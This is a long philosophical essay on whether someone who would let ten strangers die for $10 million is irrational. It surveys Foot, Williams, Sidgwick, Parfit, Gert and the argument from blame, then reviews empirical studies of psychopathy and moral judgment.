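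According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot tried to ground our reasons to be just and charitable in nature. On her view, we judge living things by how their kind lives. A plant with blight is defective, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head isn't if it gets along as well as other blue tits. Human beings act on reasons, so their will is defective if they fail to respond to reasons as human life requires. Foot thought that people who lack justice and charity have this defect, because we depend on one another's having those virtues. Other people's needs therefore give us reasons, alongside our own interests, desires, friends and families.

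If Foot is right, the taker would fail by a standard of practical rationality that applies to her as a human being. Foot didn't think moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, and wrote that it is "not always rational to give help where it is needed". For example, a prisoner of war may lie to save his own life. But it would be strange to extend this exception to a taker who wants a yacht.

The taker might ask why she should care about being a good specimen of her kind, any more than a tapeworm should. Foot could answer that tapeworms don't act on reasons, and that the question assumes a view Foot came to reject, that a reason must connect with something the taker already cares about. Foot pointed out that we don't require this connection when we judge ordinary foolishness. We call someone foolish for wrecking her future on a passing whim, and we change any theory of reasons that implies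 otherwise.

This is a good defence, but it means that Foot's late view can't be independent evidence against the taker. She let her confidence in the farm boy shape her account of rationality. A reader who is equally confident that the taker is rational could shape an account to fit that judgement, as Foot had done in 1972. We can't appeal to biology to decide between the two accounts either. Foot said that human good isn't a matter of survival and reproduction, since people can rightly choose to be celibate or to die for justice. We have to rely on moral reflection to say what human good is, and the taker is unmoved by the conclusions of that reflection.

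### What we can say to the taker

On Williams's view, it makes sense to tell the taker about the ten people who would die before she accepts the money, and to ask her to picture their last days, because this might connect with something she already cares about. We can say she has a reason to refuse, but this is a hopeful guess about what she would find if she thought harder. Williams later suggested that blame can work in the same way, by appealing to a person's wish to be respected by people she respects. If the taker has no such wish and no sympathy, then on his view we should stop saying she has a reason to refuse, though we can still call her cruel and try to stop her. Foot would have said much the same in 1972, and would have added that people who care about the ten can band together against her.

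According to McDowell and Scanlon, an agent who would take the payoff has a reason to refuse it whether or not she could ever be brought to see it, though McDowell would not expect arguing with her to achieve much. In her later work, Foot could say that the agent is choosing badly as well as wickedly. Schroeder could say that even what the agent wants for herself gives her a reason to refuse, but she could fairly ask how. None of them offers an argument that is sure to change her mind, but this is not a fair objection, since nobody expects a theory of evidence to persuade a flat-earther.

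The views differ more clearly over what the taker could say about herself years later. Suppose she takes the money, and an illness later changes her completely, in a way that no reasoning from her old motives could have. She can't bear to think of the ten. If Williams is right, she can truthfully say that she did something monstrous and that she now has reasons she didn't have then, but not that she had a reason to refuse and failed to see it. Yet she would probably want to say exactly that, and people who have changed in this way often describe their past as a kind of blindness. Williams could reply that she is reading her present concerns into her past self, who didn't share them.

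## How much moral reasons weigh against self-interest

Suppose the ten deaths did give the taker a reason to refuse. She also had a reason to accept, because $10 million would have bought her a house by the sea and decades of comfort. Whether she was substantively irrational depends on how the two reasons compare. If her reason to refuse was decisive, she was irrational to ignore it. If the money gave her sufficient reason to take it, taking it was rationally permitted, however wicked it was.

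### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick came to doubt that moral reasons and self-interest can be compared. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found two principles that both seemed rational. According to egoism, each person ought to do whatever will bring her the most happiness over her whole life. According to utilitarianism, she ought to do whatever will bring about the most happiness overall, counting her own no more than anyone else's. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) explains that, on Sidgwick's view, there is no stronger reason to follow either principle when they conflict, so practical reason can't tell us what we ought to do, all things considered.

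Sidgwick wanted to reject egoism but couldn't find an argument against it. If an egoist claims that his happiness is good in itself, a utilitarian can reply that other people's happiness must be good for the same reason. But the egoist can avoid this by claiming only that he ought to aim at his own happiness. Sidgwick thought that no argument could then show the egoist that he must also aim at other people's happiness, because the distinction between one person and another is fundamental. A painful filling today spares me toothache next year, but if I suffer to spare a stranger toothache, nothing in my life makes up for it.

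The distinction between persons may explain why the taker has a special reason to look after herself, but it doesn't follow that this reason is strong enough not to be outweighed by other people's lives, however many. The ten strangers are separate people too, and her house by the sea doesn't make up for any of their deaths. Sidgwick had only failed to find a proof that their lives could outweigh her self-interest, which doesn't show that they can't.

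Sidgwick wasn't happy with this position, and the first edition of his book ended with the word "failure". *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* points out that two conflicting principles can't both be self-evident. Sidgwick thought that only a just God could remove the conflict, by ensuring that doing one's duty is always in one's interest in the end. Anyone who took the money would then end up worse off, much as they would if they were sent to prison, but the payoff case rules out punishment.

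Some philosophers now defend a more radical view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls normative pluralism. On this view, the taker ought morally to refuse the payoff and prudentially to accept it, and there is no further fact about what she ought to do, all things considered. It would then make no sense to ask whether the ten deaths are decisive overall.

### Parfit's imprecise comparisons

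Parfit agreed with Sidgwick that we have reasons of both kinds, but he thought we could compare them. He first had to answer the egoists, who think that self-interest always outweighs moral reasons and would call the taker irrational if she *refused* the money. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines choosing a painful death to save several others, knowing that if he let them die he would have a good life and feel no remorse. As Chappell notes, it's hard to see a fair reason to call this choice irrational.

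Parfit also thought that egoism was unstable. An egoist asks, "Why should I give up something just so that other people can benefit?" But each choice is made at a particular time as well as by a particular person, so someone could equally ask, "Why should I give up something now just so that I can benefit later?" The egoist takes the first question seriously and dismisses the second. Parfit argued that a theory should treat "I" and "now" alike, so an egoist should either care about everyone or stop requiring people to care about their own futures. This is a problem for egoism, but the taker could respond by dropping that requirement and doing whatever she most wants now.

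In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that neither kind of reason always outweighs the other. When one act would be impartially best and another would be best for ourselves or the people close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. Suppose you could either save yourself from an injury or save the life of a stranger in a distant country. Parfit thought you could rationally do either, whether the injury was as small as losing a finger or as great as losing both legs. For a small enough injury, you would have decisive reason to save the stranger, but there is no exact point at which this begins.

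Moral reasons and self-interest can be compared only imprecisely, and more information wouldn't make the comparison exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of imprecision with a choice between a career in law and a career in philosophy. If the two careers were exactly equally good, an extra $100 a year for the philosopher would make philosophy the better choice. Usually it doesn't, because the careers are only roughly equal. Similarly, someone who had sufficient reason to let ten people die for $10 million might still have sufficient reason if eleven would die, although at some number her reason to refuse must become decisive.

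Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, disagrees with Sidgwick in holding that there are truths, though imprecise ones, about the relative strength of impartial and self-interested reasons. He thinks impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that we sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly. Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, objects that Parfit's own theory, which bases reasons on values, favours a view like Sidgwick's. The difficulty is presumably that "good for me" and "good impartially" are different values, and Parfit needs to explain what makes them even roughly comparable.

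His example of the finger also makes the payoff case harder than it looks. Many people would be better off giving up a finger for $10 million, so for them missing out on the money is at least as bad as losing a finger. If losing a finger is enough to justify letting one distant stranger die, the money should be enough too. But the payoff would cost ten lives, and the example doesn't show how much more the taker would need to have at stake before she could rationally let ten people die. Her wealth also matters. If she already had a billion dollars, another ten million would hardly affect her life, and the ten deaths would clearly be a decisive reason to refuse.

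### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

In *Brute rationality*, Gert (2004) argues that a reason has two strengths, not the single strength we have been assuming. Its *justifying strength* is its power to make an otherwise irrational action rational. Its *requiring strength* is its power to make it irrational not to do something that you could otherwise rationally leave undone.

Suikkanen's *Normativity of Reasons* (2004) describes the example that motivates this distinction. Suppose you could save forty starving, ill children by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone, where you might be killed. Taking such a risk without a good reason would be irrational, but saving the children makes it rational. Now suppose you could have the same chance of saving forty children by giving $200 to charity. People who keep the $200 may be selfish, but we don't usually call them irrational.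 So the children's need seems strong enough to justify risking your life but too weak to require you to give up $200. If it had only one strength, we would have to conclude that $200 matters at least as much as a serious risk of death. Gert concludes that their need has a great deal of justifying strength and little or no requiring strength.

Consent works similarly in morality. A patient's consent can make it permissible for a surgeon to cut him open, but it doesn't by itself oblige the surgeon to operate.

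Parfit could resist by saying that the children's need is roughly level with both $200 and the risk of death. This is consistent, because two things can each be roughly level with a third without being level with each other. *Requiring and justifying* argues that the distinction between two strengths handles such cases better than an appeal to reasons that we can't compare exactly. A comparison that stretches from $200 to a risk of death would have to be extremely rough. Parfit could instead say that you have decisive reason to give the $200, and that we are too used to keeping our money to notice. This seems to me the better reply, but it implies that most comfortable people often act against decisive reasons.

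Gert also gives a test for irrational acts, which Miller reports in the review *Brute Rationality*. Roughly, an act is irrational if it puts the agent at real risk of significant pain, disability, loss of pleasure or freedom, or early death, without enough chance that the agent or anyone else will avoid a similar harm or get a benefit that makes up for it. Only harm to the agent can make an act irrational on this test.

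The taker passes this test easily, because the money doesn't harm her. She would also pass if she refused, because saving ten lives would more than make up for her loss. Gert's view therefore allows people to be very generous or very selfish without being irrational.

Suikkanen offers a counterexample in which a woman could save a drowning man by throwing him a rope, with no risk and almost no effort. He begs her to, but she does nothing. We would suspect that something had gone wrong in her mind, which suggests that his need has requiring strength after all. Gert can accept this but say that the requiring strength is much weaker than the justifying strength. The test would then need changing, since the woman loses nothing by not throwing the rope. It would also become an open question whether ten deaths have enough requiring strength to make taking $10 million irrational.

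According to Gert, we can roughly tell whether we regard an act as irrational by asking whether anyone could recommend it to a friend. Suikkanen also objects that if we then call the taker's choice immoral but rational, we seem to condemn it and recommend it at once. I don't think this is a serious problem, since a driving instructor can tell a pupil that a manoeuvre is legal and still advise against it. Miller's objection to Gert's test is more troublesome. A sufficiently depraved adviser could sincerely recommend almost anything, so if we count every possible adviser, almost nothing will be irrational. We could count only sensible advisers, but then we would already need to know what is sensible.

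### Four choices

The differences between these views are easier to see if we vary what the agent and the strangers stand to lose. In the table, "you may" and "you must" refer to what is rational, not what is moral.

| You can save... | Sidgwick | Parfit | Gert |
|---|---|---|---|
| your own life or one stranger's | You may save yourself; saving the stranger is less clear | You may save yourself; saving the stranger is less clear | You may do either |
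| your own life or several strangers' lives | You may do either | You may do either, unless there are very many strangers | You may do either |
| $10 million for yourself or ten strangers' lives | You may do either | No exact answer | You may do either, unless the deaths have enough requiring strength |
| your finger from a scratch or a million strangers' lives | You may do either | You must save the million | You may do either, unless the deaths have some requiring strength |

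If you can save either your own life or one stranger's, the two sorts of reason don't really conflict. Assuming you both have equally good lives ahead, neither death is impartially worse, and self-interest favours saving yourself. So Sidgwick's principles, taken together, seem to count against dying for a single stranger. Parfit's rule doesn't apply directly, since it is about cases in which one act is impartially better, but he could still say the comparison is too rough to make the sacrifice irrational. Gert's test most clearly allows the sacrifice, because the stranger avoids exactly the harm that you suffer.

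When several strangers would die, all three views let you save either yourself or them. But as the number of strangers grows, Parfit must eventually say that you ought to give up your life, and he can't say at what number. Sidgwick never has to say this, and neither does Gert, as long as the requiring strength of other people's deaths stays low however many die.

The last row is close to Hume's scratched finger, except that the agent survives. If there are no truths about how Sidgwick's two kinds of reason compare, then someone could save her finger from a scratch, let a million people die and do nothing contrary to reason. The example is also a problem for normative pluralists, because we seem to know what to do when a trivial selfish reason conflicts with an enormous moral one, without first asking which kind of "ought" is meant. A pluralist could answer that the moral "ought" is the only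 one we care about in such a case. But then we should be puzzled when the sizes are reversed and someone can avoid losing both legs by breaking a promise to return a library book on time, and we aren't puzzled by that either.

This seems a good reason to reject the strict form of Sidgwick's dualism, but it doesn't settle the payoff case, where the agent's stake falls between avoiding a scratch and saving their own life. On Parfit's view, the boundary between those two cases is blurred, and the taker is irrational if $10 million falls on the same side as the scratch. To show that it does, we would need to know how to weigh money against lives in cases where reasonable people disagree.

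### The argument from blame

We could try to avoid this weighing altogether. Almost everyone would blame the taker, and some philosophers think we can't sensibly blame someone for doing what she had good enough reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Stephen Darwall and Douglas Portmore as defenders of this approach. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, quotes Portmore's version, which runs like this for the taker:

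1. If morality requires her to leave the money, she is blameworthy for freely and knowingly taking it.
2. She is blameworthy for taking it only if she doesn't have sufficient reason to take it.
3. So if morality requires her to leave it, she doesn't have sufficient reason to take it.
4. If she doesn't have sufficient reason to take it, she has decisive reason to leave it.
5. So if morality requires her to leave it, she has decisive reason to leave it.

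Portmore uses "blameworthy" to mean that it would be fitting for the taker to feel guilty and for others to feel indignant, as it is fitting to fear something dangerous. Guilt could be fitting even though the taker won't feel it. The first premise rests on the common idea that doing wrong without an excuse deserves blame, and the taker has no excuse. The second premise is plausible because someone who can show that she had good enough reason for what she did seems to have answered her critics.

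If the argument works, it applies to every moral requirement, however minor. Dorsey attacks it with cases in which little is at stake. Sarah has promised a friend that, as a political statement, she will speak to the Queen first and greet her with "Hey there, Queensie!", but she follows protocol instead. Andrea goes to a distant university because she wants to, although she could have lived at home and helped her parents, who were devastated by her younger sibling's death. Perhaps both act wrongly, but Dorsey finds it hard to believe that either acts irrationally, and thinks we can be confident of this before we settle whether they act wrongly.

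A rationalist can reply that Andrea does nothing wrong. Portmore holds that non-moral reasons, including self-interested ones, can make an act morally permissible even though they can't make it morally required. If Andrea's reasons for leaving home are strong enough, they justify her morally as well as rationally. Dorsey doubts that this covers every case, since it is hard to see how royal protocol could morally justify breaking a promise.

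The examples don't help the taker much. Dorsey repeatedly sets aside the truly awful cases, and agrees that a great performance wouldn't be rationally justified if the dancer had to murder someone to give it. To reject the claim that morality *always* gives a decisive reason, Dorsey needs only one case in which it doesn't. So someone could agree about Sarah and Andrea and still think that ten deaths give a decisive reason not to take the money.

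Dorsey replies directly to the argument from blame by challenging its first premise. If wrongdoing deserves blame whether or not the person had sufficient reason for it, then sufficient reason doesn't protect anyone from blame, and the second premise is false. If wrongdoing deserves blame only because nobody ever has sufficient reason to do wrong, then the first premise assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Dorsey suggests that people deserve blame for acting against decisive reasons, and that wrongdoing usually deserves blame because it usually involves doing so.

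This is a good objection to the general argument, but a critic of the taker doesn't need a claim about all wrongdoing. The critic can start from our confidence that *this* person is blameworthy. If she is, the second premise implies that she lacked sufficient reason. Dorsey could ask how we know the taker is blameworthy if we haven't first compared her reasons. But we often know that someone deserves blame without making that comparison, and it would be strange to tell the families of the ten not to be angry until we had made it.

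The second premise is the weaker one in the taker's case. If those families were told that $10 million gave her sufficient reason to let their relatives die, they would probably still blame her, precisely for letting such a reason count for so much. Someone who agrees with Gert can say that blame depends on how a person treats others, and that having enough to gain doesn't excuse her. Portmore can reply that blame would then mean little, since we would be condemning her while conceding that she had no decisive reason to do otherwise. Foot and Williams were willing to condemn people on those terms, calling them villains or brutes without claiming that they had ignored a reason.

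Pummer argues in *Impermissible Yet Praiseworthy* that an act can be wrong, unexcused and still praiseworthy overall, which raises a different problem for the link between wrongdoing and blame. Suppose a man may stay out of a collapsing building because going in will crush his arms. He goes in and saves one child, though he could have saved two without further harm to himself. Leaving the second child seems wrong, yet he has done something far more admirable than staying outside. We might reply that he deserves praise for saving one child and blame for leaving the other. Either way, the person who takes the payoff has done nothing to earn praise.

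Even if the argument from blame is sound, it doesn't establish how strong anyone's reasons are. It implies that anyone who acts wrongly acts against decisive reasons, so we can infer decisive reasons from wrongness, or infer from their absence that an act wasn't wrong. Portmore, in *Précis*, describes giving up utilitarianism partly because it requires unreasonable sacrifices and so conflicts with the view that we always have decisive reason to do what morality requires. Similarly, if we somehow learned that the taker had sufficient reason to take the money, the argument would imply that taking it wasn't wrong. Nearly everyone is surer that it was wrong than of any theory about reasons, so we will naturally conclude instead that she had decisive reason not to take it. But that conclusion rests mostly on our certainty that she acted wrongly.

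Parfit allows that people sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly, which creates a difficulty for his view. *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* argues that if we can have even *decisive* reason to act wrongly, then we should decide what to do by asking whether we have sufficient reason for our acts, not whether they are moral. Parfit himself thought that if we often had decisive reason to act wrongly, this would undermine morality. Someone who takes the payoff would welcome that result, since she already thinks an act's wrongness is irrelevant to whether she should do it.

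### Giving up the word "wrong"

In *Why It's OK to Be Amoral*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa recommends that we stop using moral judgements to decide what to do, and replace "ought" with "want". One of his complaints is that moralists count the same reason twice. If an act will hurt someone, that is a reason not to do it. Moralists then treat the act's wrongness as a second reason, one that overrides everything else. De Sousa can't see what this second reason adds, since the act is wrong only because it will hurt someone.

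He also complains that moral considerations intrude on every part of life and encourage guilt and self-righteousness. But he doesn't recommend living like the taker. He wants to be kind and fair and to avoid harming people, and he thinks he has good reasons for this because he cares about them. He and the taker are both amoralists in that neither gives any weight to the fact that an act is wrong, but only the taker is also indifferent to the deaths.

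We can accept much of de Sousa's criticism without changing our minds about her. Suppose that wrongness adds no further reason, and that calling a reason "moral" tells us only what it is about, such as harm to other people. Then we count nothing twice, and no reason wins just because we call it moral. The ten deaths can still count against taking the money, and if they outweigh it, that is because ten people will die. Crisp (1996) takes a similar position in *The dualism of practical reason*, holding that we have reasons both to promote the good impartially and to pursue our own good, and suggesting that it would be better to avoid talking about moral requirements.

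De Sousa would probably not accept this defence of the deaths as reasons, because he thinks that all our reasons depend on our desires. He can tell the taker that he wants the ten to live, but if she doesn't, he has nothing to say about what she has reason to do. His view also has trouble with people whose kindness runs out. A man who loves his difficult uncle may still not want to drive across town to visit him in hospital for the fifth time in a week. If he also cares about doing what he ought to do, he may go anyway, but De Sousa can rely only on his affection.

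His complaint about double counting affects the argument from blame. If an act's wrongness isn't a further reason, proving that the taker acted wrongly doesn't add a reason for taking the money or for refusing it. Whether she had decisive reason to refuse still depends on how ten deaths compare with $10 million, and someone who never used the word "wrong" would face the same comparison.

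## How people who care little about others reason

Philosophers can make the imaginary taker as clear-headed as they need, but real people who care very little about others may reason less clearly. If they also reason badly about other things, we might suspect that indifference to ten deaths is a symptom of the same fault. If they reason well, it's harder to see callousness as a failure of reason. Both sides have therefore turned to research on psychopathy.

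### How psychologists measure psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers usually assess offenders for it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A clinician interviews the person, reads the official records, and gives up to two points for each of 20 items. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, Hare counts people as psychopaths if they score 30 or more, though some researchers set the threshold lower.

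The first of the checklist's two main parts covers feelings and behaviour towards others, including glib charm, shallow emotions and lack of remorse. The second covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life, including early behavioural problems and living off other people. The taker fits only the first part, whose eight items are worth at most 16 points. A callous woman with a steady job, careful habits and no criminal record would fall far short of the diagnosis. So if diagnosed psychopaths are reckless as well as callous, this is partly because the checklist picks out people who are both.

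### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

By about the age of three, children can tell that some rules depend on authority and others don't. In the usual test, which Sackris describes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, researchers ask people whether pupils could do something if the teacher allowed it. Most people say that pupils could then speak without raising their hands but could not hit one another, and explain that hitting hurts someone.

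In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in England distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, which an authority can suspend. The other offenders did, but the psychopaths treated most conventional rules as if no authority could suspend them. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, give the example of judging it just as forbidden to wear pyjamas to a restaurant as to hit the waiter. However, Blair's subjects were in custody, and someone who hopes to be released has a motive to say that everything is forbidden.

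In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked 109 offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, to sort misdeeds into moral and conventional ones. They told the offenders that exactly half belonged in each group, so no one could do well by calling every misdeed moral. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

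Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that telling the offenders how many items belonged in each group made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and a clever person can often sort such items by noticing how other people use the word "moral". Offenders who scored high on the emotional items of the checklist also did worse, and those items describe the trait the taker has. So the retest doesn't fully show that callous people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But an offender who can't tell assault from a breach of the dress code isn't much like the taker, who knows what morality forbids.

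### Knowing and not caring

In a 2010 study, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. In one dilemma, you can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flipping a switch that sends it towards one person. In another, you have to push a man off a bridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, as with the switch, than by direct physical contact, and the groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Yet in a separate stress test, only the psychopaths showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths "know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care".

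This would describe the taker perfectly, but the study is weak support for it. It included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the dilemmas, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the others did, by 20 to 40 percentage points. Participants were also asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right. In three dilemmas the harm would benefit only the person causing it, and the psychopaths were no more likely than the others to say yes. But 29% of the psychopaths were in custody for murder and 21% for theft, so we shouldn't put much trust in what they said they would do.

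In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice one person to save several and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling for others, were more likely to say that they *would* do it, but no more likely to say that it was *acceptable*. This fits the idea that such people know right from wrong but don't care better than the Dutch result does, although the students were not offenders and their choices were hypothetical.

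*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), the largest summary of the research, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like the one about the train, and at 0.10 with poor performance on tests of moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1% of the variation in scores on the reasoning tests.

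Even these small differences aren't clearly mistakes. The "unusual" answer to the dilemmas is to kill one person to save several, which utilitarians think is correct. In the reasoning tests, people judge, for example, which considerations matter most when a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Those who think mostly about punishment and their own interests score low, so an egoist could do badly without contradicting himself or misunderstanding the story.

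Some evidence, however, points to abnormal moral judgement in people high in psychopathy. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a study by Samantha Fede and colleagues of about 250 prisoners, in which men with high psychopathy scores were more likely to label wrong acts "not wrong". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in how well they understand society's.

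Larsen (2020) argues in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* that researchers have tested too extreme a theory. They assumed that psychopaths have no emotions, and so predicted that psychopaths would be unable to make moral judgements at all. If psychopaths have weaker emotions than other people, their judgements should differ by degrees. This fits the small correlations, and would also mean that few psychopaths are as completely indifferent as the taker.

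Sackris doubts that anyone could lose only the capacity for moral judgement. He argues that we judge moral questions with the same general ability we use for everything else, and that the brain has no separate moral faculty that could be damaged. Researchers have attributed psychopathy to many different brain regions, and a recent analysis of 25 brain-imaging studies replicated none of the findings of an earlier analysis, although both used 16 of the same publications. If Sackris is right, someone with good judgement about money and people can presumably judge moral questions too, and callousness must be something other than an inability to judge.

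### Punishment, money and the future

Evidence that psychopaths are bad at looking after their own interests would help the rationalist more. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis, described patients who didn't learn from punishment and didn't plan ahead. In a later experiment, David Lykken found that psychopathic people reacted less to a signal that an electric shock was coming and were worse at avoiding the responses that brought shocks.

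Recent work separates the traits that Cleckley grouped together. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports a 2025 study in which people with more callous traits learned less from painful punishments, and their brains responded less when the pain came. They learned more readily from personally meaningful rewards, while people who scored high on charm and manipulativeness learned less from such rewards.

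Learning less from pain isn't obviously irrational. If a shock bothers you less than it bothers me, you have less reason to avoid it. It becomes irrational when someone minds the punishment a great deal, knows it's coming, and still does nothing to avoid it. A burglar who hates prison but keeps leaving fingerprints acts against his own desires, as Howard did when he refused his injections.

People high in psychopathy look after their own interests at least some of the time. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy* combined the results of experiments in which people played games for money. People with higher psychopathy scores cooperated less, but they considered possible retaliation as much as anyone else. Someone who takes the payoff would behave similarly, because she does not want to help other players but pays attention to what they can do to her.

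### Nichols and Zarpentine against the rationalists

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue against a form of moral rationalism, the claim that our capacity for moral judgement comes from reason and not from feeling. If that were true, people with defective moral judgement should have some defect of reason. But the psychopaths in Blair's 1995 study seemed to have defective moral judgement and to reason normally. They lacked a normal emotional response to other people. In another experiment, Blair and colleagues measured men's skin responses to pictures and found that psychopaths reacted less than other offenders to crying faces but just as much to sharks and snakes. Nichols concluded that moral judgement depends on feelings of this kind.

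His argument relies on the 1995 result, which now looks shaky. It also concerns where moral judgements come from, not whether wrongdoing is irrational. Someone could agree that we need sympathy to notice that a stranger's death matters, and still think that the death gives everyone a reason not to cause it. Similarly, a blind man has a reason to stay on the pavement when a bus is coming, even though he can't see it.

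Zarpentine uses the same research against Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem*. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If we have reasons to be moral, all fully rational people would want to do what morality requires.
2. Psychopaths don't want to, because they lack certain feelings and not because they reason badly.
3. So a psychopath could be fully rational and still not want to do what morality requires.
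4. So we have no reasons of the kind that Smith described.

Zarpentine concludes that we should look for a foundation for morality other than reason, since it's more certain that there are moral requirements than that they are requirements of reason. Psychopaths seem to be real examples of the man Philippa Foot imagined in 1972, who treats the moral "should" as most of us treat the "should" of etiquette.

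Smith might say that a psychopath's desires would change if the psychopath tried to fit them together and justify them as a whole. Zarpentine answers that the desires might already fit together. Smith can't reply that the psychopath lacks true beliefs about what is desirable, since that would make Smith's theory circular.

Smith could also call the psychopath arrogant for holding to his opinion when nearly everybody disagrees. But Zarpentine thinks this is arrogant only if we can expect rational people to agree in the end, and the psychopath can reasonably doubt that. Even existing moral agreement, about slavery for example, may not be the result of reasoning. Zarpentine cites Richard Rorty's suggestion that people changed their minds because "sad and sentimental stories" moved them. Smith no longer relies on the charge of arrogance.

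These replies are good, but the argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Evidence that psychopaths lack a feeling doesn't show that the feeling is all they lack. For Smith, a fully rational person also has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, a standard no actual person meets.

### Maibom and Kennett in defence of reason

Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality at least as well as those who attribute it to missing emotions. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism about moral judgement. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, groups the two papers together as arguing that psychopaths have rational deficits as well as emotional ones.

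This is an effective answer to someone who says that psychopaths are rational and therefore that rationalism is false. It doesn't show that their callousness is a fault of reasoning, because a person can be both callous and imprudent without being callous *because* he is imprudent. Many people are imprudent without being callous. *Study finds many psychiatric disorders have heightened impulsivity* (Beattie, 2019) reports an analysis of more than 40 studies, which found that people with many different disorders tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* describes an experiment in which a significant proportion of ordinary volunteers kept making choices that brought penalties, even after repeated penalties and clear information about how to avoid them. They knew what they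 were choosing and thought it was the best way to earn points, so we wouldn't conclude from their choices that they were cruel.

Imprudence and callousness could have the same cause without both being mistakes. A rationalist could suggest that a psychopath can't be moved by any suffering he isn't feeling at the moment, whether it is his own next year or someone else's today. This would be a modern version of Nagel's comparison between prudence and altruism, and it may be true of some people. But colour-blindness can lead an electrician both to connect the wrong wires and to wear socks that don't match. The wiring is an error by his own standards, while the socks are an error only if he wanted them to match. Similarly, the psychopath makes a mistake when he ignores his own future pain, because he will mind it, but he may never mind anyone else's.

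Psychologists could get better evidence by training callous people to plan ahead. If they became kinder as their planning improved, that would be some evidence that bad reasoning had been making them callous. If they only became better at getting away with things, that would be evidence that it hadn't.

### What an impaired group can't tell us

Even if every psychopath ever tested reasoned badly, a callous person could still reason well, and researchers would have trouble finding her. They recruit many of their subjects in prisons and secure hospitals, where careful criminals are under-represented. The taker will never be caught, so she would never be in the sample. Cima and colleagues mention a study of psychopaths outside prison whose moral judgements did not differ from those of a comparison group, but those judgements are little evidence of how well they managed their own affairs.

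Studies of an impaired group also cannot prove that an amoralist can reason flawlessly. Psychopaths are much less like the taker than philosophers sometimes assume. In the Dutch study, the seven psychopaths with recorded IQ scores averaged about 82. If such people ignore a stranger's death, a rationalist can always say that they would have cared if they had thought more clearly. To show that a taker can be coherent, we have to rely on examples like the one who subtracts 0.1 for each death, whose consistency we can check by arithmetic.

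Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means that they are bad at pursuing their own ends, Zavaliy thinks the charge doesn't fit the research. If it means that they fail to respond to reasons, psychologists can't test the charge without first deciding what the reasons are. A psychologist can count it as an error when a man ignores a penalty he wants to avoid, but counting it as an error when he ignores a stranger's death requires assuming that the death gives him a reason, which Foot and Williams denied.

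Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, recommends that rationalists stop looking for a separate defect in psychopaths' reasoning. Drawing on work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, Coates argues that feelings are part of how we respond to reasons. On this view, someone who feels nothing about ten deaths is responding badly to a reason, even if she plans well and saves for her old age. This seems a better defence than Maibom's, because it applies to the taker as well as to reckless criminals. But it still needs the premise that the deaths are a reason for her, because otherwise her lack of feeling is not a failure of reason.

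### Ordinary people and a stranger's pain

People who aren't psychopaths also weigh money against harm to others. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) put volunteers into anonymous pairs and let one member of each pair, the decider, choose whether to earn more money in exchange for extra electric shocks, which were painful but not dangerous. The shocks would go to the decider in some choices and to the other person in the rest, but the decider always kept the money. On average, deciders wanted more money per shock to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves, but many still accepted extra shocks for the stranger when the payment was high enough.

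Shocks that a volunteer has agreed to risk are very different from deaths, and most of these deciders would presumably be horrified by the taker. They were much kinder than a selfish person would be, and a strict egoist would have to call them irrational for it. But they would still let someone else be shocked for enough money, so if a critic calls the taker irrational for trading other people's suffering for money at all, the criticism applies to many of them too. To avoid this, the critic has to say that the taker's mistake is valuing a stranger's life too little, and no test of how well she reasons about her own affairs would detect that.

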